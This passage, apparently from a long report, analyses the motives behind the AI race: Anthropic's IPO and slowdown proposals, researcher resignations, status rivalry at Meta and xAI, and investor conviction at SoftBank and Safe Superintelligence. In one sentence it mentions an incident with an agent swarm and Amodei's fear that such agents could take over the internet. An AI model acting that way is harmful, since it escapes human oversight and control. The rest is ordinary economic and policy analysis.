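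Fundraising put the structure under more strain. When Anthropic published its founding argument, the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that it never discussed the incentives of the company's founders, investors or employees, all of whom would "face enormous net incentives to accelerate". A lab that insists on studying frontier models has to pay for them, and the cost rises with every generation. In November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The offering increased the number of people who lose money if Anthropic slows down. It is poor evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a company seeking profit would have done the same as one that sincerely believed it had to stay at the frontier.

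Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026) reports that the prospectus for the offering acknowledges existential risks. Lawyers put risks in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, which makes the acknowledgment weaker evidence of conviction.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that it sometimes, but not always, makes sacrifices to do the right thing, and that in some cases it had less choice than it appeared to.

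### The researchers who left

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

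Anthropic did not immediately answer the Associated Press. It had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

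Hubinger's admission is awkward for Anthropic's founding argument. In 2023 the company considered a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and said it should always act as though this might be true unless it had sufficient evidence against it. If the scenario were true, the company said, its job would be to warn of the danger and help stop development. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". The two positions are compatible, but the burden of proof has moved from showing that safety is achievable to showing that it isn't.

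Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier labs that October. Bengio (2026) rejects each American company's claim that it must win the race because only it will use AI morally, and he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely. He accepts that researchers have real reasons to stay, including better access to information and resources. But he thinks safety work inside the labs is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

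An Anthropic researcher could answer Bengio with a version of the company's own argument, that if they leave, someone less careful will take their job. This is quite persuasive for one researcher but less so for several hundred, because Anthropic would struggle to replace that many, and Bengio was writing to all of them. A mass departure might slow Anthropic down, or it might leave the company just as fast but less careful, in which case the third premise of its founding argument would no longer hold.

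Bengio has an interest here, since the non-profit he runs, LawZero, is trying to build safe AI and wants to hire these people. But he also admits to having made the mistake he thinks they are making. Motivated reasoning kept him in the field for years, because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

### The calls to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for government help with slowing down together. Amodei adopted their phrase in his September essay, days after Coxon resigned. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI was playing a growing part in building its successors and because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

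Public pressure may have affected when he published, but Anthropic had wanted to coordinate for some time. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, could make a joint slowdown illegal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic, well before it was leading the field, asked American regulators to clarify what safety coordination they would allow.

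In November Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own. It also delayed pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy the model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei was willing to extend it.

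Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Amodei was talking about what Anthropic risks losing to its competitors and Lifland about what the world gains while research continues. A lab can make a real sacrifice and achieve almost nothing, which is why, on the coordination account, labs seldom try.

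In Lifland's model, the waiting periods would do more. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait as AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it would come about two months later. Lifland considers even this far too little. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and a serious attempt at a deal with China, while Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

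One LessWrong commenter asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Outsiders can't easily check this, though the evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit presumably could. Another commenter noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. That may be a better sign than the delay, because those researchers will still be working on safety after pretraining starts.

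OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The objection is reasonable, but it illustrates how two labs that say they want to slow down can fail to do so, since each has an incentive to prefer a measure that restricts it less.

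David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that protect it from competitors. The chipmaker Nvidia had made a similar accusation in 2025, when it described Amodei's calls for more regulation as lobbying against open-source AI (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic replied by defending its support for limits on chip exports, which it said would help to secure America's lead and let democratic values shape AI. Amodei had already denied on the Lex Fridman podcast that AI companies were making up the risks to capture regulators.

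The accusation has some merit. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than a start-up can, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". But the waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mostly restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and says that obeying a federal AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits, whereas a company that wanted only protection would have asked for a single lenient federal law and immunity for anyone who followed it.

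## Status among founders: Meta and xAI

Anthropic's founders said they joined the race because somebody careful had to be in it. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, is much less afraid of AI than they are, and he already had one of the most profitable businesses in the world. Yet in 2025 he offered individual researchers hundreds of millions of dollars to help him catch up. In 2023, Elon Musk registered xAI, a rival to OpenAI, in the same month that he asked every lab to pause. One possible reason is that both men wanted to be first for its own sake.

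### Why a founder might pay for rank

*Social status and economic performance* (Weiss and Fershtman, 1998) defines status as a ranking of people by their traits, assets and actions. Status motivates people only because they largely agree on who ranks where. The amount of status is fixed, so five labs can't all rise in the ranking in the same year, though they can all make more money. If they all spend more to rise, they may still finish in the same order.

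Someone who wants only profit would stop spending once the expected return fell below the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta could spend another $10 billion on chips and expected to get $8 billion back. A profit-seeker would refuse, but a founder might accept the $2 billion loss to overtake a rival. If the rival did the same, neither would overtake the other and each company would be $2 billion poorer. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes but owns about an eighth of its shares, so he could approve the spending, bear only about $250 million of the loss, and get most of the glory if Meta came first.

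Seeking status also differs from fearing a rival's control. Someone who fears what a rival would do with AGI should worry less if a person they trust takes the lead, and someone who wants profit should accept a profitable second place, but a status-seeker would be unhappy with either outcome. In practice the motives are hard to separate, because founders tend to distrust whoever is ahead of them.

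*Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) argues that some contests for rank are worse than others. Weiss and Fershtman note that a person can have several ranks, depending on which group is comparing. One lab could therefore be proud of its free models and another of its safety record, and both could be satisfied. This works less well if the founders mostly care what the other founders think, and they all judge each other by who reaches superintelligence first.

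There is some evidence that chief executives spend company money to gain status. Rice Business' *Failing To Win Awards Can Drive CEOs To Risky Decisions* describes a study of large American companies between 1996 and 2010. After a close competitor's chief executive won a magazine award, the losers' acquisitions rose 8.2 per cent more than those of a control group, and their value rose 70.9 per cent more. The deals also earned less than those the same companies had made before the award. A competitor's award seems unlikely to make a company a better purchase. However, *Competing with Superstars*, which also used media awards, found that winners' competitors took more risks, innovated more and did well on the stock market. The two studies therefore disagree about whether shareholders lose when executives react to a rival's fame.

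*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment that comes closer to AI. Pairs of players could choose unsafe actions that paid more right away and moved them ahead faster, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. Players who fell behind acted less safely. However, they were playing for payoffs the experimenters set, so they may have wanted the money rather than the rank.

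### Meta's attempt to catch up

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, the latest of its freely downloadable models, and many developers were disappointed. They also found that Meta had entered a different version, tuned for conversation, in a popular ranking where users vote on chatbots' answers. Meta had lost standing among the people who build AI, even though Zuckerberg told Patel that spring that almost a billion people used its AI assistant every month.

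Within months Zuckerberg had set up a superintelligence group and made a $14.3 billion deal with the data company Scale AI to bring in its founder, Alexandr Wang. Fortune (2025) found his vision "strangely small" beside those of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, since he seemed to imagine superintelligence as a pair of glasses that helps you be a better friend. If conviction had driven the campaign, one might have expected a grander vision before the spending started. (Zuckerberg may also just be better at spending than at visions.)

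That September he conceded that AI might be a bubble. According to Fortune (2025), he said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he thought the risk was "higher on the other side". He meant the risk of building too slowly. Meta had recently committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and other infrastructure through 2028.

This sounds like a man who has stopped counting, but the sums can work. Suppose that building fast wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late, and that there is one chance in five of its coming early. Building fast then pays if being caught out would cost Meta more than

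(0.8 × $200 billion) / 0.2 = $800 billion

The stock market valued Meta at nearly $2 trillion at the time, so a hard-headed investor who thought being late might destroy two-fifths of the company's value could have agreed with Zuckerberg. We can't tell from the remark whether he wanted rank or profit, though he must have taken the prospect of superintelligence seriously.

He set out his beliefs at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He wrote that he did not understand why people who expect AI to end most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". He plans to give everyone a superintelligent assistant, so that people and institutions can keep one another in check. He argued that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so power will favour individuals only "if our beliefs and principles lead".

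Parts of the letter fit this conviction poorly. Zuckerberg wants several frontier labs with different values to check each other, and anyone who wants that should be content for Meta to be one of them. He also writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced models, which is a commercial reason for being first. He defends distillation, training one model on another's outputs, which is most useful to a company that is behind. But he opposes measures that would delay American models, even though a delay might have held up the labs ahead of Meta.

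The letter promises Meta's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for new models and to review each release against them. Zuckerberg seems to be giving up only a little power, since he controls the votes that elect the directors.

The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). Meta then released image and video models, and in October the more capable Muse Wonder. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave the standard version of Muse Wonder 44 points on its index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. By then Meta had also released Muse Ember, which scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task. A cheap model like Ember is very useful to a company that wants to offer AI free to billions of people, but would have been of little use to a founder who cared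 only about first place.

### Who accepted Meta's offers

Meta's hiring campaign was something like a natural experiment, because people at several labs had to decide whether to accept offers far above the usual pay. But Meta chose whom to approach, and journalists mostly heard about the largest offers, so it was not a clean experiment.

*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Zuckerberg visited candidates at home, sometimes bringing homemade soup. He hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI, and Ruoming Pang from Apple for hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Altman said that Meta was offering some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to 智东西, Meta's spokesman replied that only a few leadership posts came with total pay of that size.

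Several researchers chose jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic over Zuckerberg's offers, according to the investor Deedy Das, whose firm has invested in Anthropic and whom Fortune (2025) cites. TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) relays a report that staff at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, refused packages worth between $200 million and more than $1 billion. TechSpot's *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers* attributes such refusals to mission and values, but acknowledges that most engineers don't refuse.

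The most famous refusal came from Andrew Tulloch, who had hesitated over OpenAI's pay cut in 2016 and later co-founded Thinking Machines. He reportedly turned down a package with bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined Meta a few months later. He waited until Meta had launched its new Muse models before leaving in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, could not establish why he left. Tulloch could look like an idealist or a mercenary, depending on which of these three decisions is taken as evidence.

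Refusing an enormous offer can also be a good investment. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and the stock market valued it at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, roughly 28 times as much. Imagine an Anthropic researcher in mid-2025 who would forfeit $20 million in shares by accepting $100 million from Meta. If she saw a 20 per cent chance of a 28-fold rise, and otherwise expected to get nothing, her shares were worth

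0.2 × 28 × $20 million = $112 million

on average, before allowing for new shares that would dilute hers. A cautious person would still take the $100 million. But a researcher who thought AGI was near had good reason to expect the rise, so her belief in the mission and her interest in money both told her to stay.

Money also helps explain why Thinking Machines found it harder to keep staff. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Meta were offering shares that researchers could turn into cash, sometimes within months, while people at OpenAI and Anthropic could hope for a stock-market listing. Options in a younger start-up looked riskier. By August, four of Thinking Machines' co-founders had left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

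Broader data on job moves put Anthropic ahead. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured how many of each company's hires over two years were still there. Fortune (2026) published figures from the research firm Zeki on researchers and advanced engineers.

| | Recent hires who stayed (SignalFire, May 2025) | Arrivals per departure in 2025 (Zeki) | Share of people leaving DeepMind who went there, year to August 2026 (Zeki) |
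|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 22 | 25% |
| **OpenAI** | 67% | 5.7 | 14% |
| **Meta** | 64% | 3 | 21% |

SignalFire published its figures before Meta's campaign began, so the big offers did not cause Meta's low retention. The second column partly measures growth, because a young company that is hiring quickly has many arrivals and few people who have been there long enough to want to leave. Meta does better in the third column, having attracted more of DeepMind's leavers than OpenAI did. It could still hire prominent people in August 2026, when *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported the researcher's move from OpenAI. But by then Pang had left, and so had Jiahui Yu, one of the 11 key people Zuckerberg had named when he announced the group a year earlier. Yu said he wanted to work on something crucial to humanity's future that few people were exploring.

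Amodei refused to match Meta's offers in 2025. According to OODA Loop, he said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and that employees were staying anyway. A year later, a source told Axios that Amodei worried about people joining Anthropic for the money. His worry makes sense, given how valuable Anthropic's shares had become.

Axios also lists non-financial reasons for moving, including access to computing power and influence over what a lab builds. A recruiter told the outlet that researchers were motivated partly by money and by "some ego about changing the world", but nobody has measured how much each motive matters.

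### Musk's second AI company

Musk registered X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023 as its only director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. In February he had texted Altman that the fate of civilisation was at stake. Later in March he signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reported the filing only in April, so people who read the letter when it came out did not know that one of its best-known signatories had just founded a lab.

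When Musk was asked at the 2026 trial why he had not disclosed this, he said that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. This is a weak answer, since people had paid attention to the letter partly because of who signed it.

The pause would have done little to slow Musk's company, which had no model, let alone one better than GPT-4, and it would have given the company six months to catch up with OpenAI. His signature is therefore poor evidence that he feared AI, since someone who wanted only to catch up would have signed too. But someone in a prisoner's dilemma could also sign and still build, if they wanted everyone to stop and expected that nobody would. Musk gave roughly this explanation when he launched xAI in July. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would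 try to "grow an AI in a good way" (NBC San Diego).

According to Fortune (2023), Musk also said that a person could be only "a spectator or a participant", and that he did not want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI". He had the same worry about Google in 2015. But by 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already competing, so the world was not unipolar. If Musk mainly distrusted Altman, he could have backed Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders too. He may have distrusted Anthropic as well, but by then he must have trusted few people to build AGI.

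Musk's testimony in 2026 makes his distrust harder to interpret. He told the court that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). xAI also seeks a profit, so by that standard it can't be safe either. The main remaining difference between the two companies is who runs them. Judge Gonzalez Rogers told lawyers that despite the risks Musk described, his own company was "in the exact same space" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

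Musk founded xAI a few months after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, which fits a personal rivalry with Altman. Rivalry also fits his OpenAI co-founders' recollection that in 2017 he needed everyone to know he was in charge. But ChatGPT had also just revealed an enormous market, so an investor with no feelings about Altman might have started a lab at the same time.

xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Musk had suggested a similar arrangement for OpenAI in 2018, when he wanted Tesla's revenue to pay for its research. In court he said that xAI had a "very small market share" and was only "technically" a competitor of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand*. It suited him to play down the competition, but if he was right about the market share, xAI's early customers do not explain why he kept paying for it. He may have expected it to earn much more later,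 or thought that a world without his AI would be dangerous, or disliked losing.

In November 2026, International Business Times UK reported that Musk had admitted his unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would surpass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. He had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown that September, so he was again asking for restraint while trying to catch up. The comparison is also weak evidence against a feud with Altman being his main motive, because he was measuring himself against Anthropic.

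### Rank as an investment

Everything that looks like vanity in these two cases might also be sensible business, because high status makes hiring cheaper. *Labor Market Advantages of Organizational Status*, a study of large American law firms, found that high-status firms were more likely to hire partners away from more profitable competitors, apparently because people value an employer's prestige as well as their pay. If AI researchers are similar, Meta had to make such enormous offers partly because Llama 4 was poorly received, and a better reputation would save it money on every later hire.

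Rank also helps a lab win customers, who can't easily test every model and may pick the one with the best reputation. *A Status-Based Model of Market Competition* argues, using evidence from investment banks, that higher-status firms have lower costs for a given quality, which protects them when competitors bid against them. Investors must judge labs years before most of the profits arrive, so they may also rely on rank. A lab with better staff and more capital can then build a better model, which raises its rank again. If this is right, a profit-seeking lab should spend heavily to be first, and might reasonably lose money for years.

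But *The Cost of Status* argues that companies may also accept a relatively steep loss of profit to gain or keep status, and tests this on a decade of competitive bidding.

Profit-seeking and status-seeking would lead to different behavior if a higher rank stopped being profitable. Suppose Meta could rent a rival's better model for much less than the cost of building its own, with no danger of the rival cutting it off. A profit-seeker would rent the model and close the superintelligence group, while a status-seeker would keep trying to beat it. A more practical test would measure the returns on what labs spend just after a competitor overtakes them. If that money earned as much as their other spending, being overtaken would merely have alerted them to a good investment. If it reliably earned less and they kept spending anyway, as the losers of the magazine awards did, status would be the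 better explanation.

It is too early to run this test on Meta, which is still building its data centres. But Meta is a good case to test because its shareholders can't vote Zuckerberg out, whereas shareholders at most companies would eventually remove a founder who kept paying too much to be first.

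## Investors and believers: how conviction raises capital

Zuckerberg can pay for Meta's data centres out of advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such business when they started, so they had to persuade investors to fund them. They mainly offered a forecast that AGI was coming and that anyone who owned part of it would become extraordinarily rich. A founder who sincerely believes this forecast and cares very little about riches can still raise money with it.

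### The capital loop

The forecast of AGI makes enormous returns conceivable, so investors pay for computing power. The lab uses it to build better models, which make the forecast more credible, and investors then offer more money. In exchange, they get claims on the company that limit the founders' freedom to slow down.

A forecast alone raises little money. DeepMind's founders had much the same forecast in 2010, and it took them a year to raise about £2 million. Investors are more easily persuaded when the person asking has already built something impressive, or when they see other investors getting rich. They lose interest if the promised dates pass without results. Higher interest rates also make fundraising harder, because they make distant profits worth less today.

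Turning money into better models depends on scaling laws continuing to hold and on having enough chips and electricity to buy. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same period its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. This looks like the loop at work, though OpenAI also needs computers to serve its customers, so some of the added capacity was a result of the revenue.

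*Investing with Conviction to Lead the ASI Era* (Clavel, 2026) reports that AI companies received $211 billion of venture capital in 2025, more than half of the world total. OpenAI's next funding round, which closed in spring 2026, was for up to $122 billion. Venture funds cannot sustain investment on this scale for long, so labs and their backers have turned to lenders and the stock market. This changes who has to believe in AGI, because venture investors can wait for it, while lenders must be repaid on a fixed date whether or not it has arrived.

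Investors can constrain a lab by attaching conditions to their money. In 2019 OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and capped their returns. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out different terms. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, would make a second payment of up to $30 billion if OpenAI changed the way it divided its profits among investors, staff and the non-profit. Otherwise the payment would be only $10 billion. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and SoftBank and its partners paid in full. OpenAI had already announced plans to restructure three months before the deal, but under the deal, abandoning them would have reduced the second payment by up to $20 billion.

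Rent may be a tighter constraint than shares. OpenAI has agreed to long leases on data centres, including a 20-year lease on a huge complex in Ohio. It will owe that rent even if it decides the next model is too dangerous to train. It could still pause training and use the buildings to run its existing models for customers. But a lab signs a lease that size because it expects to sell much more AI than it does now, and it can't easily do that with its existing models while rivals release new ones.

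### What a small chance is worth

Safe Superintelligence shows that a forecast can attract capital before a company has anything to sell. Ilya Sutskever founded the company in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. They said their only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that they would sell nothing until they had built it. That September, Reuters reported that the company had raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, with ten employees. By April 2025 the reported valuation was $32 billion. The company had released no model in those seven months, so its own results can't explain the sixfold rise. Investors were relying on Sutskever's record and on the progress other labs were making.

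They were not necessarily being foolish. Suppose that success would make the company worth $5 trillion and that failure would make it worth nothing. If the chance of success is 1 per cent, the company is worth

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

and $32 billion is a bargain. If the chance is half of 1 per cent, it is worth $25 billion and investors overpaid. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so nobody has a reliable way to tell a 1 per cent chance from a chance half that size. A believer and a sceptic could therefore disagree about whether to invest while agreeing that the company will almost certainly fail.

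This ignores the wait. An investor who wants 10 per cent a year and expects to wait ten years needs about 2.6 times their money back on average. The chance of success they need is then

valuation × 2.6 / value if the company succeeds

The table applies this to Safe Superintelligence and to three of OpenAI's valuations, leaving out the effect of later share issues.

| Company and date | Valuation | Chance needed if success is worth $5 trillion | Chance needed if success is worth $20 trillion |
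|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe Superintelligence, April 2025** | $32 billion | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| **OpenAI, 2024** | $150 billion | 8% | 2% |
| **OpenAI, spring 2025** | $300 billion | 16% | 4% |
| **OpenAI, spring 2026** | $852 billion | 44% | 11% |

OpenAI has over a billion users and would be worth something even if AGI never came, so the chances needed to justify investing are lower than these. Still, someone could invest in OpenAI as a long shot in 2024. By 2026 an investor had to think that enormous success was fairly likely, or that the success would be even larger.

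Larger investments also make misjudging the chance of success more expensive. At the 2026 valuation, $30 billion bought about 3.5 per cent of OpenAI. If success is worth $20 trillion, an investor who puts the chance at 20 per cent would value that stake at about $54 billion today and expect to gain $24 billion. An investor who puts it at 5 per cent would value the stake at about $14 billion and expect to lose $16 billion, and neither can prove the other wrong.

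Investors can profit from AGI companies without believing in AGI if they can later sell their shares to someone else at a higher price. OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold between 2024 and spring 2026. An investor who thought AGI was nonsense, but expected other people to become more excited about it, would have done very well. Some people have to sincerely believe in AGI for this to work, but not every investor does, so the amount of money in AI is a poor measure of how many investors expect AGI.

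Sutskever wanted to escape the last part of the loop, in which obligations make a lab hurry. When he founded the company, he said its business model would protect safety from short-term commercial pressure. A company with no customers can't lose them to a competitor, so this is plausible. But in November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release something earlier if superintelligence turned out to be far off. Gross had already left for Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the whole company. Even investors who accept a long wait will eventually want a return on their shares in a company valued at $32 billion.

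### Masayoshi Son's mission

Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder and chief executive, is probably the most important investor to describe AI as a personal calling. "I think I was born to realize ASI," he told shareholders in June 2024 (Daniel, 2024, *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*). ASI is artificial superintelligence, which Son expects to be ten thousand times more intelligent than people. He said his earlier investments had been a warm-up. Two years later he told shareholders that talk of an AI bubble was "blasphemy against AI" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son*).

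His annual letters give some idea of where this comes from. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) describes a crisis of confidence in the autumn of 2022 that left him convinced his mission was the evolution of humanity. He had since lost his father to cancer, and his mother had had a stroke. He hoped that superintelligence would prevent such illnesses. He opens the same letter by saying that he checks SoftBank's net asset value (its holdings minus its debts) "every day without fail" and that maximising it is the company's primary objective.

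By 2026 he had set a target for it. Son (2026), in *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, aims to raise net asset value from ¥74 trillion to ¥1 quadrillion by 2042, but says that "this is not about pursuing money" and that his father would scold him if it were. He also writes that he can't settle for anything less than being number one. Money, status and the hope of a transformed world all appear within a few pages, and Son doesn't seem to feel any tension between them. (Most investors would find a target of ¥1 quadrillion hard to reconcile with indifference to money.)

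He has backed his language with large investments. SoftBank put $2.2 billion into OpenAI from September 2024, and called it "the partner closest to achieving" AGI when it committed much more the following March. It paid $7.5 billion of that in April 2025, and SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) announced the remaining $22.5 billion that December. SoftBank then made three payments of $10 billion each in April, July and October 2026. With some smaller purchases, it invested a total of $64.6 billion for about 13 per cent of the company. Tangermann's *Softbank CEO Who’s Invested $64 Billion in OpenAI Says It’s “Blasphemy* (2026) reports that no other investor had committed as much.

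SoftBank paid this money, whereas donors did not pay most of the $1 billion they pledged to OpenAI in 2015. SoftBank borrowed much of what it paid. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes a temporary loan of $40 billion. SoftBank also sold its stake in Nvidia in 2025 to free up funds. According to Parameter, the credit-rating agency S&P changed its outlook for SoftBank from stable to negative in March 2026 in response to the OpenAI commitment.

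SoftBank is also paying for data centres. In January 2025 Son and Altman joined President Trump at the White House as he announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. The partners said they would start spending $100 billion immediately. Musk wrote on X that they didn't have the money. He was suing OpenAI at the time and had a motive to belittle the plan, but he was right to distinguish the announced sum from money in hand, because the partners would have to finance the $500 billion project by project.

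One way to finance such projects is to have a tenant. Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, reports that OpenAI has signed long leases on SoftBank-backed data centres in Texas and Ohio. The Ohio complex is planned to use eight gigawatts, more than four times OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025. SoftBank owns part of OpenAI, is building data centres for it, and depends on it to pay the rent. SoftBank has also borrowed $10 billion on terms that require it to put up more cash or repay the loan if the value of OpenAI's shares falls far enough.

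While OpenAI's valuation rises, this arrangement funds its own growth. By March 2026, SoftBank had recorded a $45 billion gain on OpenAI, almost none of it received in cash. Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026) reported that the gain made SoftBank more confident about investing again. Financial Times' *SoftBank profits surge on $25bn gain for OpenAI stake* quotes the analyst Atul Goyal, who called this a "self-reinforcing valuation loop" and estimated that SoftBank had supplied about $60 billion of the $70 billion that OpenAI raised in a year. His figure looks too high, because SoftBank's announcements add up to only $44.6 billion since 2024. He may have counted money it had promised but not yet paid.

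SoftBank did not invent OpenAI's valuation, since other investors paid the same price and provided about three quarters of the 2026 round. But several of them, including Nvidia and Amazon, sell OpenAI chips or computing power, which gave them a reason to invest that had little to do with whether the price was right.

The timing fits fairly well with the idea that Son invested out of belief. He announced his calling three months before SoftBank first invested in OpenAI, and in 2010 SoftBank had published a vision of computers that think for themselves. But SoftBank already owned about 90 per cent of the chip designer Arm, whose shares had soared as investors got excited about AI, so by 2024 he was already making money from his calling.

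Son tends to invest on conviction. He was just as sure about WeWork, a company that rented out office space, and lost billions on it. Clavel puts the total gain of the fund that holds SoftBank's OpenAI shares at $21.8 billion since it began. The gain on OpenAI was $45 billion, so the fund's other investments had together lost about $23 billion. An investor who only wanted returns might have taken those losses as a reason to trust his convictions less. Son decided to put $30 billion more into OpenAI. A purely profit-seeking investor might have done the same, though probably with less borrowed money.

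### Is AGI a story for raising money?

In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the sociologist Jens Beckert offers a general theory of why investors act on stories about the future. He argues that people making economic decisions often can't calculate the odds because the situation is too new, so they act on "fictional expectations", descriptions of a future that they treat as if it were going to happen. These expectations aren't necessarily false, since even a plan for an ordinary factory is fictional in Beckert's sense until somebody builds it.

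Beckert's theory describes the investors in Safe Superintelligence well. Their calculation depended on a difference of half a percentage point that nobody could measure, so they had to decide whose story to believe. But investors would behave the same way whether the story was right or wrong, so the theory can explain how belief in AGI raises money without settling whether AGI is coming.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, takes a more hostile view. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified date, so almost nobody can check the promise now. This vagueness makes it outlast ordinary hype, which fades when a particular product disappoints. A company that promises a specific drug has trouble recovering if the drug fails, but one that promises AGI can change the definition, the date or the use. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks this keeps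 investment coming in, gives a few investors power over the future, and makes regulation seem out of date. Frightening forecasts help sustain the hype, as hopeful ones do, because they make AGI sound powerful and its developers sound responsible.

The AI Now Institute called AGI "purely a marketing term" and saw no clear way for it to make a profit. The institute also thinks the promise of AGI protects the largest companies.

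These critics are right that promising AGI is useful. OpenAI has offered investors a definition in terms of profits and the public one in terms of benefits to humanity, each suited to its audience. But a belief can be useful to investors without having come from them. Legg was writing about safe AGI in 2009, when mentioning AGI was more likely to put investors off than to raise money. They became generous later, after the technology started working.

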